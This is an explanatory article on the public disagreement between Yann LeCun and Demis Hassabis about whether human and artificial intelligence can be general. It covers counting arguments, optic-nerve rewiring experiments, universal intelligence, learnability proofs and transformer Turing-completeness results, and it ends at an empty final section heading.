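# The Hassabis–LeCun exchange on whether general intelligence exists

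## What LeCun and Hassabis said in December 2025

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the stated goal of several of the largest AI companies. One common definition, among many, is an AI that can do everything a human can do. That definition assumes that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, disagreed in public about whether it is. LeCun holds that human intelligence is specialized, because our built-in structure makes us good at a limited set of tasks and poor or helpless at the rest. On this view, "general intelligence" is a misleading name for human-level ability. Hassabis holds that brains are general because they can learn a very wide and open-ended range of tasks. The exchange consisted of one podcast answer and a few posts on the social network X. In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, with LeCun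 as third of four authors, developed his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the field should give up AGI as its goal.

LeCun won the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks. In December 2025 he was leaving Meta after twelve years to build his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) puts his departure in November, but press reports from late December still call him Meta's outgoing AI chief. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded DeepMind and was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the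 time of the exchange. He stepped down on 5 August 2026 to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

### The podcast and the clip

The exchange began on 15 December 2025 with The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview with LeCun. Much of the episode concerned large language models, which learn by predicting text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. LeCun called the plan to reach superintelligence by training ever larger models "complete bullshit". In his view, the hardest problem in AI is matching the intelligence of a dog.

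When the conversation turned to AGI, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. He called humans' impression that their intelligence is general "simply an illusion" and gave chess as one example of something they do badly. The Decoder took its headline, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, from the same passage.

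LeCun had made the same argument in an earlier talk at Columbia University, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. He said he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" because humans are highly specialized. Columbia Engineering reported that he proposed "Advanced Machine Intelligence" as a replacement, the name he later gave his company.

On 16 December a one-minute clip of the podcast remarks spread on X.

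### Hassabis's post

Hassabis replied on Monday 22 December, six days after the clip and a week after the episode, though some coverage said he answered within hours. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and the ID of Hassabis's post, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, corresponds to about 13:37 UTC.

Hassabis wrote that LeCun is "just plain incorrect" and confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. The second term comes from Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 proposed to measure how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable,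 given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". As evidence of what brains can do, he cited the inventions of humans, who evolved for hunting and gathering, from chess to the Boeing 747.

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the most familiar kind.

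A Turing machine is an idealized computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. Given the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state, a finite table of rules specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. For example, to add one to a binary number, the head starts at the rightmost digit. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left; if it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting with 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the next to 1, then stops at 1100 (twelve). Longer tables handle harder tasks, and on the standard view some such table exists for every step-by-step procedure that anyone could write down. A task is "computable" if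 some Turing machine can do it. Some tasks are not computable; Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

A system is Turing complete if it can compute whatever a Turing machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A Middlesex University teaching slide, *Turing Complete*, lists only three things a programming language needs to qualify: carrying out instructions in sequence, choosing between them on a condition, and repeating them. The lecturer adds that, in theory, anything one can program in Java one can also program in neurons, and mentions having proved this in a paper with Emma Byrne. This claim is about what neurons could compute if somebody programmed them, not what a brain can learn to compute by itself. Physical memory is also limited, so a laptop is Turing complete only if one ignores that limit.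 Hassabis presumably used the word "approximate" to make the same allowance for brains and AI models.

Hassabis's remark about finite systems refers to the no free lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems.

### LeCun's reply and Musk's endorsement

LeCun answered on X the same day. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, he called the disagreement largely semantic. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" because he considers humans extremely specialized. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said that under real limits on time and memory it is very inefficient at most computational problems. He added that nearly every function that could exist is beyond what a brain can represent.

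Two months later, Goldfeder and colleagues weakened the concession. They granted only for the sake of argument that brains are approximately Turing complete, and remarked in passing that this is "far from an obvious fact". They also rejected the charge of confusion. They argued that humans have neither universal intelligence nor general intelligence as Hassabis uses the term, so their case does not depend on which one he means.

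Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and owner of X, sided with Hassabis, writing "Demis is right" at about 18:09 UTC, some four and a half hours after the original post. Goldfeder and colleagues name Musk alongside Hassabis as a proponent of the Turing-machine objection, although Musk offered no argument of his own. His endorsement mattered mainly for publicity. Benzinga led its report with it, and other outlets named Musk in their headlines alongside the two researchers.

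### LeCun's forecast for human-level AI

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about what general intelligence means, not about whether machines can achieve it. Several outlets nevertheless reported that they were arguing about whether AI can ever reach human-level intelligence. The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?* describes a disagreement over both questions.

In the same podcast answer, LeCun said that machines will "absolutely" match humans in all the domains where humans are good, and that he expects this to happen gradually. His optimistic estimate was 5 to 10 years, or some time between 2030 and 2035, but he said it could take 20 years or more if researchers run into unforeseen obstacles. He had also called human-level machine intelligence possible and desirable at Columbia, in the same talk in which he rejected the term AGI.

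The mistake is understandable because most people use "AGI" to mean human-level AI, and a listener who uses the word that way will hear "there is no such thing as general intelligence" as a prediction that machines will fall short. LeCun must have added to this impression when he said in the podcast that people who expect AGI in a year or two are "completely delusional", though he was objecting to their dates and methods.

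Hassabis's dates were fairly close to LeCun's. Benzinga reports his estimate as roughly a 50% chance of AGI within five years, and in January 2026 he spoke of "five to 10 years", which matches LeCun's optimistic case. The two men were not predicting exactly the same thing, and LeCun allowed that it could take much longer. Still, in December their estimates were closer to each other than either was to those of the most confident forecasters in the industry. Hassabis's colleague Legg was closer to that group. In mid-December he said on DeepMind's podcast that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028, though he used the term for something more modest, AI agents that can handle many of the cognitive tasks people do.

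### Davos, January 2026

A month later, both men spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos and said they doubted that the language models of the time would reach human level on their own. According to Kahn, each said separately that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. This is accurate for LeCun, but it is stronger than the words Kahn quotes from Hassabis.

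Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. In a later talk sponsored by Google, he said that reaching it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". He said models needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and have better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. These requirements are compatible with language models forming a large part of the eventual system. In a joint session with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, though not through models built exactly like those of January 2026.

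He also defined the term as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. An AI would have to come up with important new conjectures as well as prove existing ones, and he considered coming up with them much harder. This definition uses human ability as the standard, which LeCun had objected to in December. The post on X had instead described generality by what an architecture could learn in principle.

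LeCun, speaking at another Davos venue, the AI House, ruled out a fix of one or two breakthroughs. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", he said, or by training on text alone. He argued that language models had succeeded because language is easy. They could pass the bar exam and write code but did not deal with the physical world, and he cited the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence. In his view, they lacked a world model, an internal model that lets a system plan by predicting the consequences of its actions before it takes them. AMI Labs hopes to learn such models from video, making predictions at a more abstract level than individual pixels. LeCun also complained that the whole industry was "LLM-pilled", with every company in Silicon Valley pursuing the same approach, and said that Meta's decision to focus exclusively on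 language models was one reason he left.

Amodei made much bolder forecasts that week, telling a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. By comparison, Hassabis and LeCun looked like allies, and Kahn's article groups them together against Anthropic and OpenAI.

Their views diverged again in 2026. In May, The Decoder reported that LeCun had suggested current language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills. The same article reported that Hassabis had placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", the point at which AI begins to advance faster than people can follow. In August, Hassabis explained why he was handing over the daily running of DeepMind in a message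 to staff, included in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He wrote that he had worked towards AGI his whole life and now felt that it was "close at hand".

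## LeCun's case that human intelligence is specialized

LeCun had objected to the term "artificial general intelligence" for years before Hassabis answered him. The AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a clip from a 2019 interview with the computer scientist Lex Fridman, already contains most of his case. LeCun said that human intelligence is "nothing like general". He counted the tasks a visual system might face, described a thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve, and explained why people still feel that their intelligence is general. Fridman, only partly persuaded, agreed that humans are perhaps not "arbitrarily general" but was impressed by how many domains they can learn in.

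Meta had already adopted the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" when LeCun proposed it at Columbia in October 2024, according to Currin's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024). In February 2025 he told an audience in Paris that Meta's researchers pronounce the abbreviation "ami", the French word for "friend". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the passage, in which he calls AGI "kind of a misnomer".

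### Counting the possible tasks

The counting argument starts with the optic nerve, which carries signals from one eye to the brain along about a million fibres. LeCun simplifies by treating each fibre as either on or off, so the brain receives a million bits. A visual task, such as deciding whether the bits show a cat, is then a Boolean function, a rule that gives a yes or a no for every possible pattern of bits. LeCun asks how many of these functions exist and how many of them a brain could compute.

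Two fibres have four possible patterns: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. One returns yes only for 11 ("both fibres are on"), and another returns yes only for 01 and 10 ("exactly one is on"). Three fibres have eight patterns and therefore 2^8 = 256 functions. Five fibres have more than four billion functions. In general, n fibres have 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions, so a million fibres have 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, or about 2^(10^301,030).

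In his December 2025 reply to Hassabis, LeCun assumed that the brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each takes 32 bits to describe. That makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, which have 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible settings. Each setting computes at most one function, so this is also the largest number of functions a brain could represent. Learning does not raise this limit, because it only moves the brain from one setting to another. By these figures, a brain has enough settings for every function of 51 fibres, but not of 52. The estimate of 32 bits may be low, but a thousand times as much memory would raise the number of fibres only to 61.

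LeCun's December figures are correct, but in 2019 he gave the total number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of input patterns. If there were only that many functions, a brain with 3.2 × 10^15 bits would have far more settings than it needed, and his argument would fail.

The arithmetic is sound, but by this standard every finite device is specialized. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, the resulting memory could hold any function of up to 265 fibres, just over the 256 needed for a picture of 16 by 16 black and white dots. LeCun may be happy with this result, since he says that there is no such thing as general intelligence. But then the count doesn't distinguish humans from any other finite device, and nobody who calls humans general means that they could learn all 2^(10^301,030) functions.

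Nearly all of those functions are also patternless. The only way to specify one is to list its answer for every input, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full list. This came up in the 2019 conversation as a joke that every string of bits is random except the ones somebody can actually write down. The joke was about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string.

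Nobody could set a patternless task of this size, let alone need to learn it. People could describe far fewer tasks. A description a million pages long takes up about 2.4 × 10^10 bits, so people could describe at most about 2^(2.4 × 10^10) tasks in that space, well within LeCun's limit for the brain. His count therefore doesn't determine whether a brain could learn all of them, which depends on how the brain is built.

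### The scrambled optic nerve

In a thought experiment, LeCun imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that rearranges the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain still receives every signal, but in the wrong place. He told Fridman there was "no way in hell" that the visual cortex would learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in the world are usually related. After the shuffle, signals from two neighbouring points would reach distant neurons with no connection between them.

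The scrambled-nerve argument is stronger than the counting argument because the task it describes has a pattern. Anyone with a list of which fibre went where could undo the damage. That list would take only about 18.5 million bits, a little over two megabytes, and the brain has ample room for it. If LeCun is right, the obstacle is the brain's wiring, and a small, regular change to a familiar task is enough to make the brain fail at it.

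Experiments on ferrets come close to testing this. Neuroscientists operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed with visual input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared it with normal visual cortex, where neurons that respond to lines at the same angle sit together in patches. The rewired cortex developed such patches too, and its cells responded just as selectively to angle. But its layout was less orderly. The patches were larger, and the points around which they form pinwheels were only a quarter as dense.

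Another experiment from 2000, by von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, tested what the ferrets perceived. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the researchers rewired only one half of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when the normal half received a light and right when they heard a sound. Then they presented a light to the rewired half. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though it picked up less detail than normal vision.

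The researchers also tested which part of the brain was responsible. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that destroying the normal visual relay made little difference, whereas destroying the rewired auditory cortex left a ferret unable to detect most lights, though it still detected sounds. Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex was processing visual input, but not that it had acquired a new kind of function. Detecting a light is a simple task that does not depend on the newly formed map of angles. The original researchers had suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. On this reading, the auditory cortex could process vision because it already had much of the circuitry it needed.

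The ferret experiment does not refute LeCun, because the surgery sent an orderly picture to the auditory cortex, with neighbouring points still next to each other. Sharma and colleagues note that a map of visual space forms in the rewired cortex. LeCun's device would instead send a scrambled picture to the visual cortex.

One finding counts against LeCun. Sharma and colleagues found that visual input had partly reshaped the connections within the auditory cortex, making them more like those of visual cortex, so local wiring is not completely fixed at birth. But those connections extended only about four millimetres, whereas a random shuffle would scatter neighbouring points across the whole human primary visual cortex, which is several centimetres long. LeCun's prediction is plausible, but the ferret experiments did not test it.

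The shuffle would not affect some artificial networks. The central mechanism of a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is self-attention, which LeCun and Manyika describe as comparing inputs to each other. Suppose a transformer reads an image as single pixels and labels each one with a code for its position. The codes start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Nothing in the design marks pixels 1 and 2 as neighbours, so the network has to learn that they are from the images.

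If the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way, in training and in use, a pixel that used to come with code 1 might now come with code 738. Both codes started out random, so the learning problem is the same and the network will on average do equally well. More formally, the network's output depends only on the set of pairs (x_i, p_i), where x_i is a pixel's value and p_i its position code. Shuffling the codes to match the pixels restores the original set of pairs, and the shuffled codes were as likely a starting point as the originals.

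A convolutional network, the type LeCun is best known for, would do worse after the shuffle because it starts by combining neighbouring pixels. LeCun compared the visual cortex to a convolutional network in 2019.

The transformer's flexibility requires a lot of computation. Comparing each of a million pixels with every other takes about a trillion comparisons per layer, so practical systems usually read an image in small square patches, which restores some built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A network that has to learn which pixels are neighbours also tends to need more examples. Even so, the thought experiment is a stronger argument against the generality of brains than against that of AI models, although Hassabis had called both approximate Turing machines.

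### Problems people cannot imagine

LeCun argues that humans are specialized but seem general to themselves because they can judge their abilities only against tasks they can think of. At Columbia he put this as a tautology, saying that the problems people can imagine "are problems we can fathom or imagine". Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that humans feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

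In 2019, LeCun gave the example of a gas in a container. A few quantities, such as pressure, volume and temperature, describe it well enough for most purposes, and the equation PV = nRT relates them. A complete description would give the position and momentum of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so its complete description would need about 1.5 × 10^23 numbers. Entropy measures the information missing from the short description. LeCun said that people interpret what they do not know about the gas as heat. He added that the molecules may be moving in a highly structured way that humans are "not wired to perceive".

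The example also shows how people get past the limits of perception. Nobody can see or feel individual gas molecules, yet physicists inferred that they exist, worked out their average behaviour and defined entropy precisely. Instruments turn radio waves and magnetic fields into pictures and numbers people can read. Mathematics lets people reason about a whole class of objects without picturing its members, as LeCun does when he compares 2^(10^301,030) functions with the few a brain can represent. Hassabis did not answer the blind-spot argument directly, but the inventions he cited, "from science to 747s", depend on the same ability.

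Instruments and mathematics do not entirely remove the problem. People have to suspect that a pattern exists before they build an instrument to look for it, and they may be unable to use the pattern even when they have the data. One example is protein structure prediction, the work for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. Biologists had known for decades that a protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its shape, but no human expert could reliably predict the shape from the sequence unaided. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do it. This supports LeCun's view of the unaided brain, although people also posed the problem and built the system that solved it.

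Humans would feel general whether they were general or were specialized and unable to notice. LeCun's blind-spot argument is therefore a good reason not to trust the feeling, but he still needs other evidence that the blind spots are large.

### Chess and Moravec's paradox

LeCun's most concrete example is chess. "We suck", he said of human players in the December podcast, as quoted by The Decoder. A player choosing a move has to consider the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 sequences, and after two moves each there are nearly 200,000. LeCun said that people lack the speed and memory to explore this tree of moves breadth-first, which means examining every move at one depth before going any deeper. Most chess programs instead follow one line at a time, which saves memory, and skip branches that cannot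 affect the choice, but they still examine millions of positions a second, which no human can do.

LeCun connected chess with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers mastered calculus decades ago, he said, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the paradox to evolution. Moving around was critical to survival, so evolution made humans very good at it, and it feels easy even though it takes a great deal of computation. Chess feels hard because it was not critical to survival.

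The paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven and that people misjudge which tasks are difficult. It is weaker evidence against generality in Hassabis's sense, which concerns what people can learn. Someone who finds climbing stairs easy and calculus hard may still learn calculus.

Hassabis made this kind of argument when he cited the invention of chess as evidence for generality. He conceded that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, may not play optimally, since he has finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis was impressed by how well a human brain could play despite these limits.

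Goldfeder and colleagues replied by asking, "Is Magnus actually any good at chess?" They argue that Carlsen is good only by human standards, because the best computers play far better and writing a program that easily beats him is no longer particularly difficult. In their view, calling humans general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it. They also point out that some animals have skills humans lack, such as echolocation, the ability to find objects by listening for echoes. Some blind people do learn to echolocate by clicking their tongues, though not nearly as well as bats.

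The comparison with computers shows that humans are far from the best possible chess players, but not that they are unable to learn chess, and Hassabis had already granted that Carlsen was not optimal. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that humans adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Carlsen is an awkward example for them because humans did not evolve to play chess. They could reply that chess draws on older abilities, such as recognizing patterns and anticipating an opponent. But the wider the range of new tasks those abilities can support, the less accurate it seems to call them "specialized".

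Hassabis's chess example also has a weakness. People invented chess for their own entertainment, with a board small enough to see at a glance and rules simple enough to teach a child. A game that humans could not learn would never have caught on, so people succeed at chess partly because they chose a game that suited them.

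## Hassabis's case that brains and AI models are general learners

Hassabis grants that every finite system specializes to some degree. His claim that brains and foundation models could in theory learn anything computable is therefore about how their architecture lets them learn, not how well they do at every task. Examples of human failure don't by themselves count against this claim, because someone can be bad at a task and still be able to learn it.

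For Hassabis's argument to hold, an architecture that can learn anything computable must be possible, and brains and AI models must resemble one. He supported both claims by comparing brains and models to Turing machines.

### General and universal intelligence

The universal intelligence that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence is a measure of performance, not of what a system can learn. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define it with a formula:

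Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

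Suppose only two environments existed. In one, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it switches. The other is chess. Let their shortest programs be 10 and 20 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the numbers simple. A chess computer that plays perfectly but never learns to switch scores 0 × 2^(−10) + 1 × 2^(−20), or about 0.00000095. A simple learner that earns 0.9 in the switching game and 0.1 at chess scores 0.9 × 2^(−10) + 0.1 × 2^(−20), or about 0.00088, more than 900 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

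AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it weighs every computable environment it might be in. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well humans would score. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is set up to process information from the human senses and "thus is quite specialised". On this point, Legg, who is Hassabis's co-founder, took a position similar to LeCun's.

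LeCun's counting argument gives every function the same weight, whereas the formula favours simple environments, so the argument does not measure universal intelligence in this sense. A brain that could handle only a vanishingly small fraction of all functions might still score well by succeeding in simple environments. The count also allows for no extra memory, so it does not measure the capacity to learn that Hassabis had in mind.

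Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans have either kind of intelligence, also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as a goal for AI. They argue that no system with finite resources could be strong in so many environments, and that the definition emphasizes ability over adaptability.

Both objections to the definition seem too strong. The formula gives every agent a score, and a higher score is meaningful even if no agent can reach the maximum. The formula also rewards adaptability, because the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, and the total reward is limited, so an agent that learns slowly may miss most of it.

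Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that humans are general in Hassabis's sense, but their argument is compatible with his claim. Hassabis described what a system could learn with enough time, memory and data. They reply that humans, with finite memory, time and attention, handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". To refute Hassabis, they would need a computable task that a learner could not master even with unlimited resources, and such tasks exist.

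### Running a program and learning one

The comparison with Turing machines shows at most what a brain could compute, while Hassabis's claim is about what it could learn. A Turing-complete system can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the program from data. For example, a laptop with enough memory can run AlphaFold, but it will not invent AlphaFold from a database of proteins.

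In 2006, four years before he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable learner can learn everything computable. He studied a very simple kind of learning, in which a predictor sees the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and forecasts the next symbol. The predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data, the same allowances Hassabis makes.

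Suppose a predictor always forecasts whichever symbol, 0 or 1, has been more common so far, and forecasts 0 when there is a tie. It will be wrong every time on a sequence made by writing down the opposite of each forecast. Before it has seen anything, it forecasts 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then forecasts 1, so the second symbol is 0. The count is now tied, so it forecasts 0 and the third symbol is 1. The sequence continues 101010… for ever, which even a child could predict.

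A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same procedure would produce another sequence on which it always fails. The procedure works against any computable predictor. It is a program only slightly longer than the predictor's, so the sequence it produces is computable. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the procedure can then choose whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor will be right at most half the time on average.

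If brains and foundation models are computable, as Hassabis's comparison implies, this result applies to them too. Legg extends it to agents that learn from rewards, because these agents have to predict which actions will be rewarded. So the claim that a system can learn anything computable, taken literally, is false for every computable system.

Hassabis could reply that he meant an architecture, not a particular system. For every computable sequence, some predictor learns it, if only because its programmer built the sequence in. An architecture that can hold any program can therefore hold a successful predictor for any such sequence. But something still has to pick the right program for each task, which is what learning is supposed to do.

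A weaker claim is still true, since Legg proved that for any limit on program length, some predictor learns every sequence that a program within that limit can generate, although the predictor must itself be about as complex as the sequences. He also found a single short predictor that learns every sequence that isn't extraordinarily slow to compute, meaning that some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for every n beyond some point. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then uses the first program whose output matches the symbols seen so far to predict the next one.

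This covers any sequence that anyone could compute in practice, so a single fixed learner can be general in a sense close to the one Hassabis meant. However, the method is far too slow to use. After 100 symbols it needs about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60, which would take a computer running a billion billion steps a second more than 10^25 times the age of the universe. The predictor's existence also doesn't show that brains resemble it. If LeCun is right about the scrambled optic nerve, the visual cortex's wiring prevents it from learning some patterns that have quite short descriptions.

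### What transformers can compute

Researchers have studied the comparison between AI models and Turing machines in detail, mainly for transformers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that much of this work concerns expressivity rather than learnability. A transformer can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it, but it can learn the function only if training finds such a setting.

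A transformer produces each token, a word or part of a word, by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare this process to a circuit of logic gates whose depth does not depend on the input's length. Computer scientists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC0. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if they have enough blank filler tokens.

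Circuits of this kind can do many steps in parallel, but they can't do a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. For example, checking whether two stations on a railway map are connected may require following many links in turn. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that a fixed number of layers is not enough to do this directly for maps of every size, assuming some standard but unproven conjectures about circuits.

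Models can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back. In 2019 Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved that this makes transformers Turing complete. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) outlines their construction, which writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. Because the text records each change to the tape, the transformer can find the symbol on the current square by looking back for the last time the machine wrote there.

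The early proofs used "hard" attention, which considers only the highest-scoring tokens, whereas real models use softmax attention, which is spread over all of them. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention, but still assumes a chain of thought of unlimited length and attention that becomes more concentrated as the text gets longer.

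A more serious idealization concerns memory. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, observe that most of the proofs let the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, or its numerical precision grow with the task. The proofs then describe a series of ever larger models, while a company deploys one fixed model. What a fixed model can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that doesn't fit in the window:

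| What the software does | Resulting power |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | A fixed amount of memory; cannot check sums of arbitrarily long numbers |
| Removes one token from the front of the text for each one it adds at the end | Memory proportional to the length of the input |
| Lets the model read from and write to an external memory | Equal to a Turing machine |

The limit on summarizing systems matters less than it may seem, because a window of a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold 10^5,000,000 different sequences. Hassabis can accept the limit because he claimed only an approximation.

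Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, also found that Turing completeness depends on external memory. They proved that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. In a long enough text, its position codes start to repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. But a system that calls transformers repeatedly and has a memory and a few simple tools can simulate any Turing machine.

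They tried both arrangements with three language models on 1,300 arithmetic problems. In one, the model had to answer in a single response. In the other, it chose and carried out one operation at a time while simple software stored the result. On problems with 30 operations, working one step at a time raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short problems, it sometimes lowered accuracy because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake.

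Some of the most direct support for Hassabis's comparison comes from his own company. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) reduced a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine, to 2,027 rules for rewriting a string of symbols. They concluded that Gemini 1.5 Pro can follow these rules with a suitable prompt and no change to its weights, and is therefore "a general purpose computer".

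This supports the claim that a foundation model can run any program, but the researchers, not Gemini, worked out the rules. Cui and colleagues also note that any system that can execute Python code is Turing complete, however bad its language model is. They conclude that Turing completeness doesn't by itself show whether a model can acquire a solution or use it reliably.

The results on learning are more limited. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under an idealized training procedure that prefers simpler transformers, examples up to some finite length are enough to find a transformer that works at every length. But the examples include the correct intermediate steps, so whoever prepares them must already have a program for the task.

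The guarantee also doesn't specify how long the examples need to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can compute this length in general, even for a class of simple programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. With fixed precision an algorithm can, but the required length may grow exponentially. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that transformers can learn a general method for problems like the railway map, but only from the right data.

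### Pens, paper and time

In his reply on X, LeCun granted that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete. He conceded little by this, since Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on paper. The person only has to follow instructions, and uses the paper as a transformer uses external memory.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, doubt that brains alone are even approximately Turing complete. This is compatible with LeCun's claim of Turing completeness, which was about a brain with paper to write on. Few people can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, although most could do it on paper.

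LeCun's objection was about efficiency. A person who carried out one simple step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second. For most computational problems, being able to finish eventually has no practical use.

Legg and Hutter made a similar point in 2007, writing that solving a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible solutions could eventually work. They took intelligence to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. This is a problem for Hassabis, because his phrase "given enough time" allows the kind of exhaustive search that Legg's short predictor performs. Generality needs some limit on time and data to be worth having, and that limit makes it a matter of degree.

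One commentator defended Hassabis by distinguishing generality from capability. The commentator argued that people are clearly general when they concentrate, and that their failure to solve some problems shows that their intelligence is limited rather than narrow. The argument fits chess well, since Carlsen would play better with more time.

The defence can't apply to every failure, though, or Deep Blue would count as a general intelligence with limited capability. A fairer test is whether more time and practice would help. Legg and Hutter pointed out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. By this test humans are much more general than Deep Blue, even if the visual cortex could never learn to interpret signals from a scrambled optic nerve.

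## Where the two disagree once the words are settled

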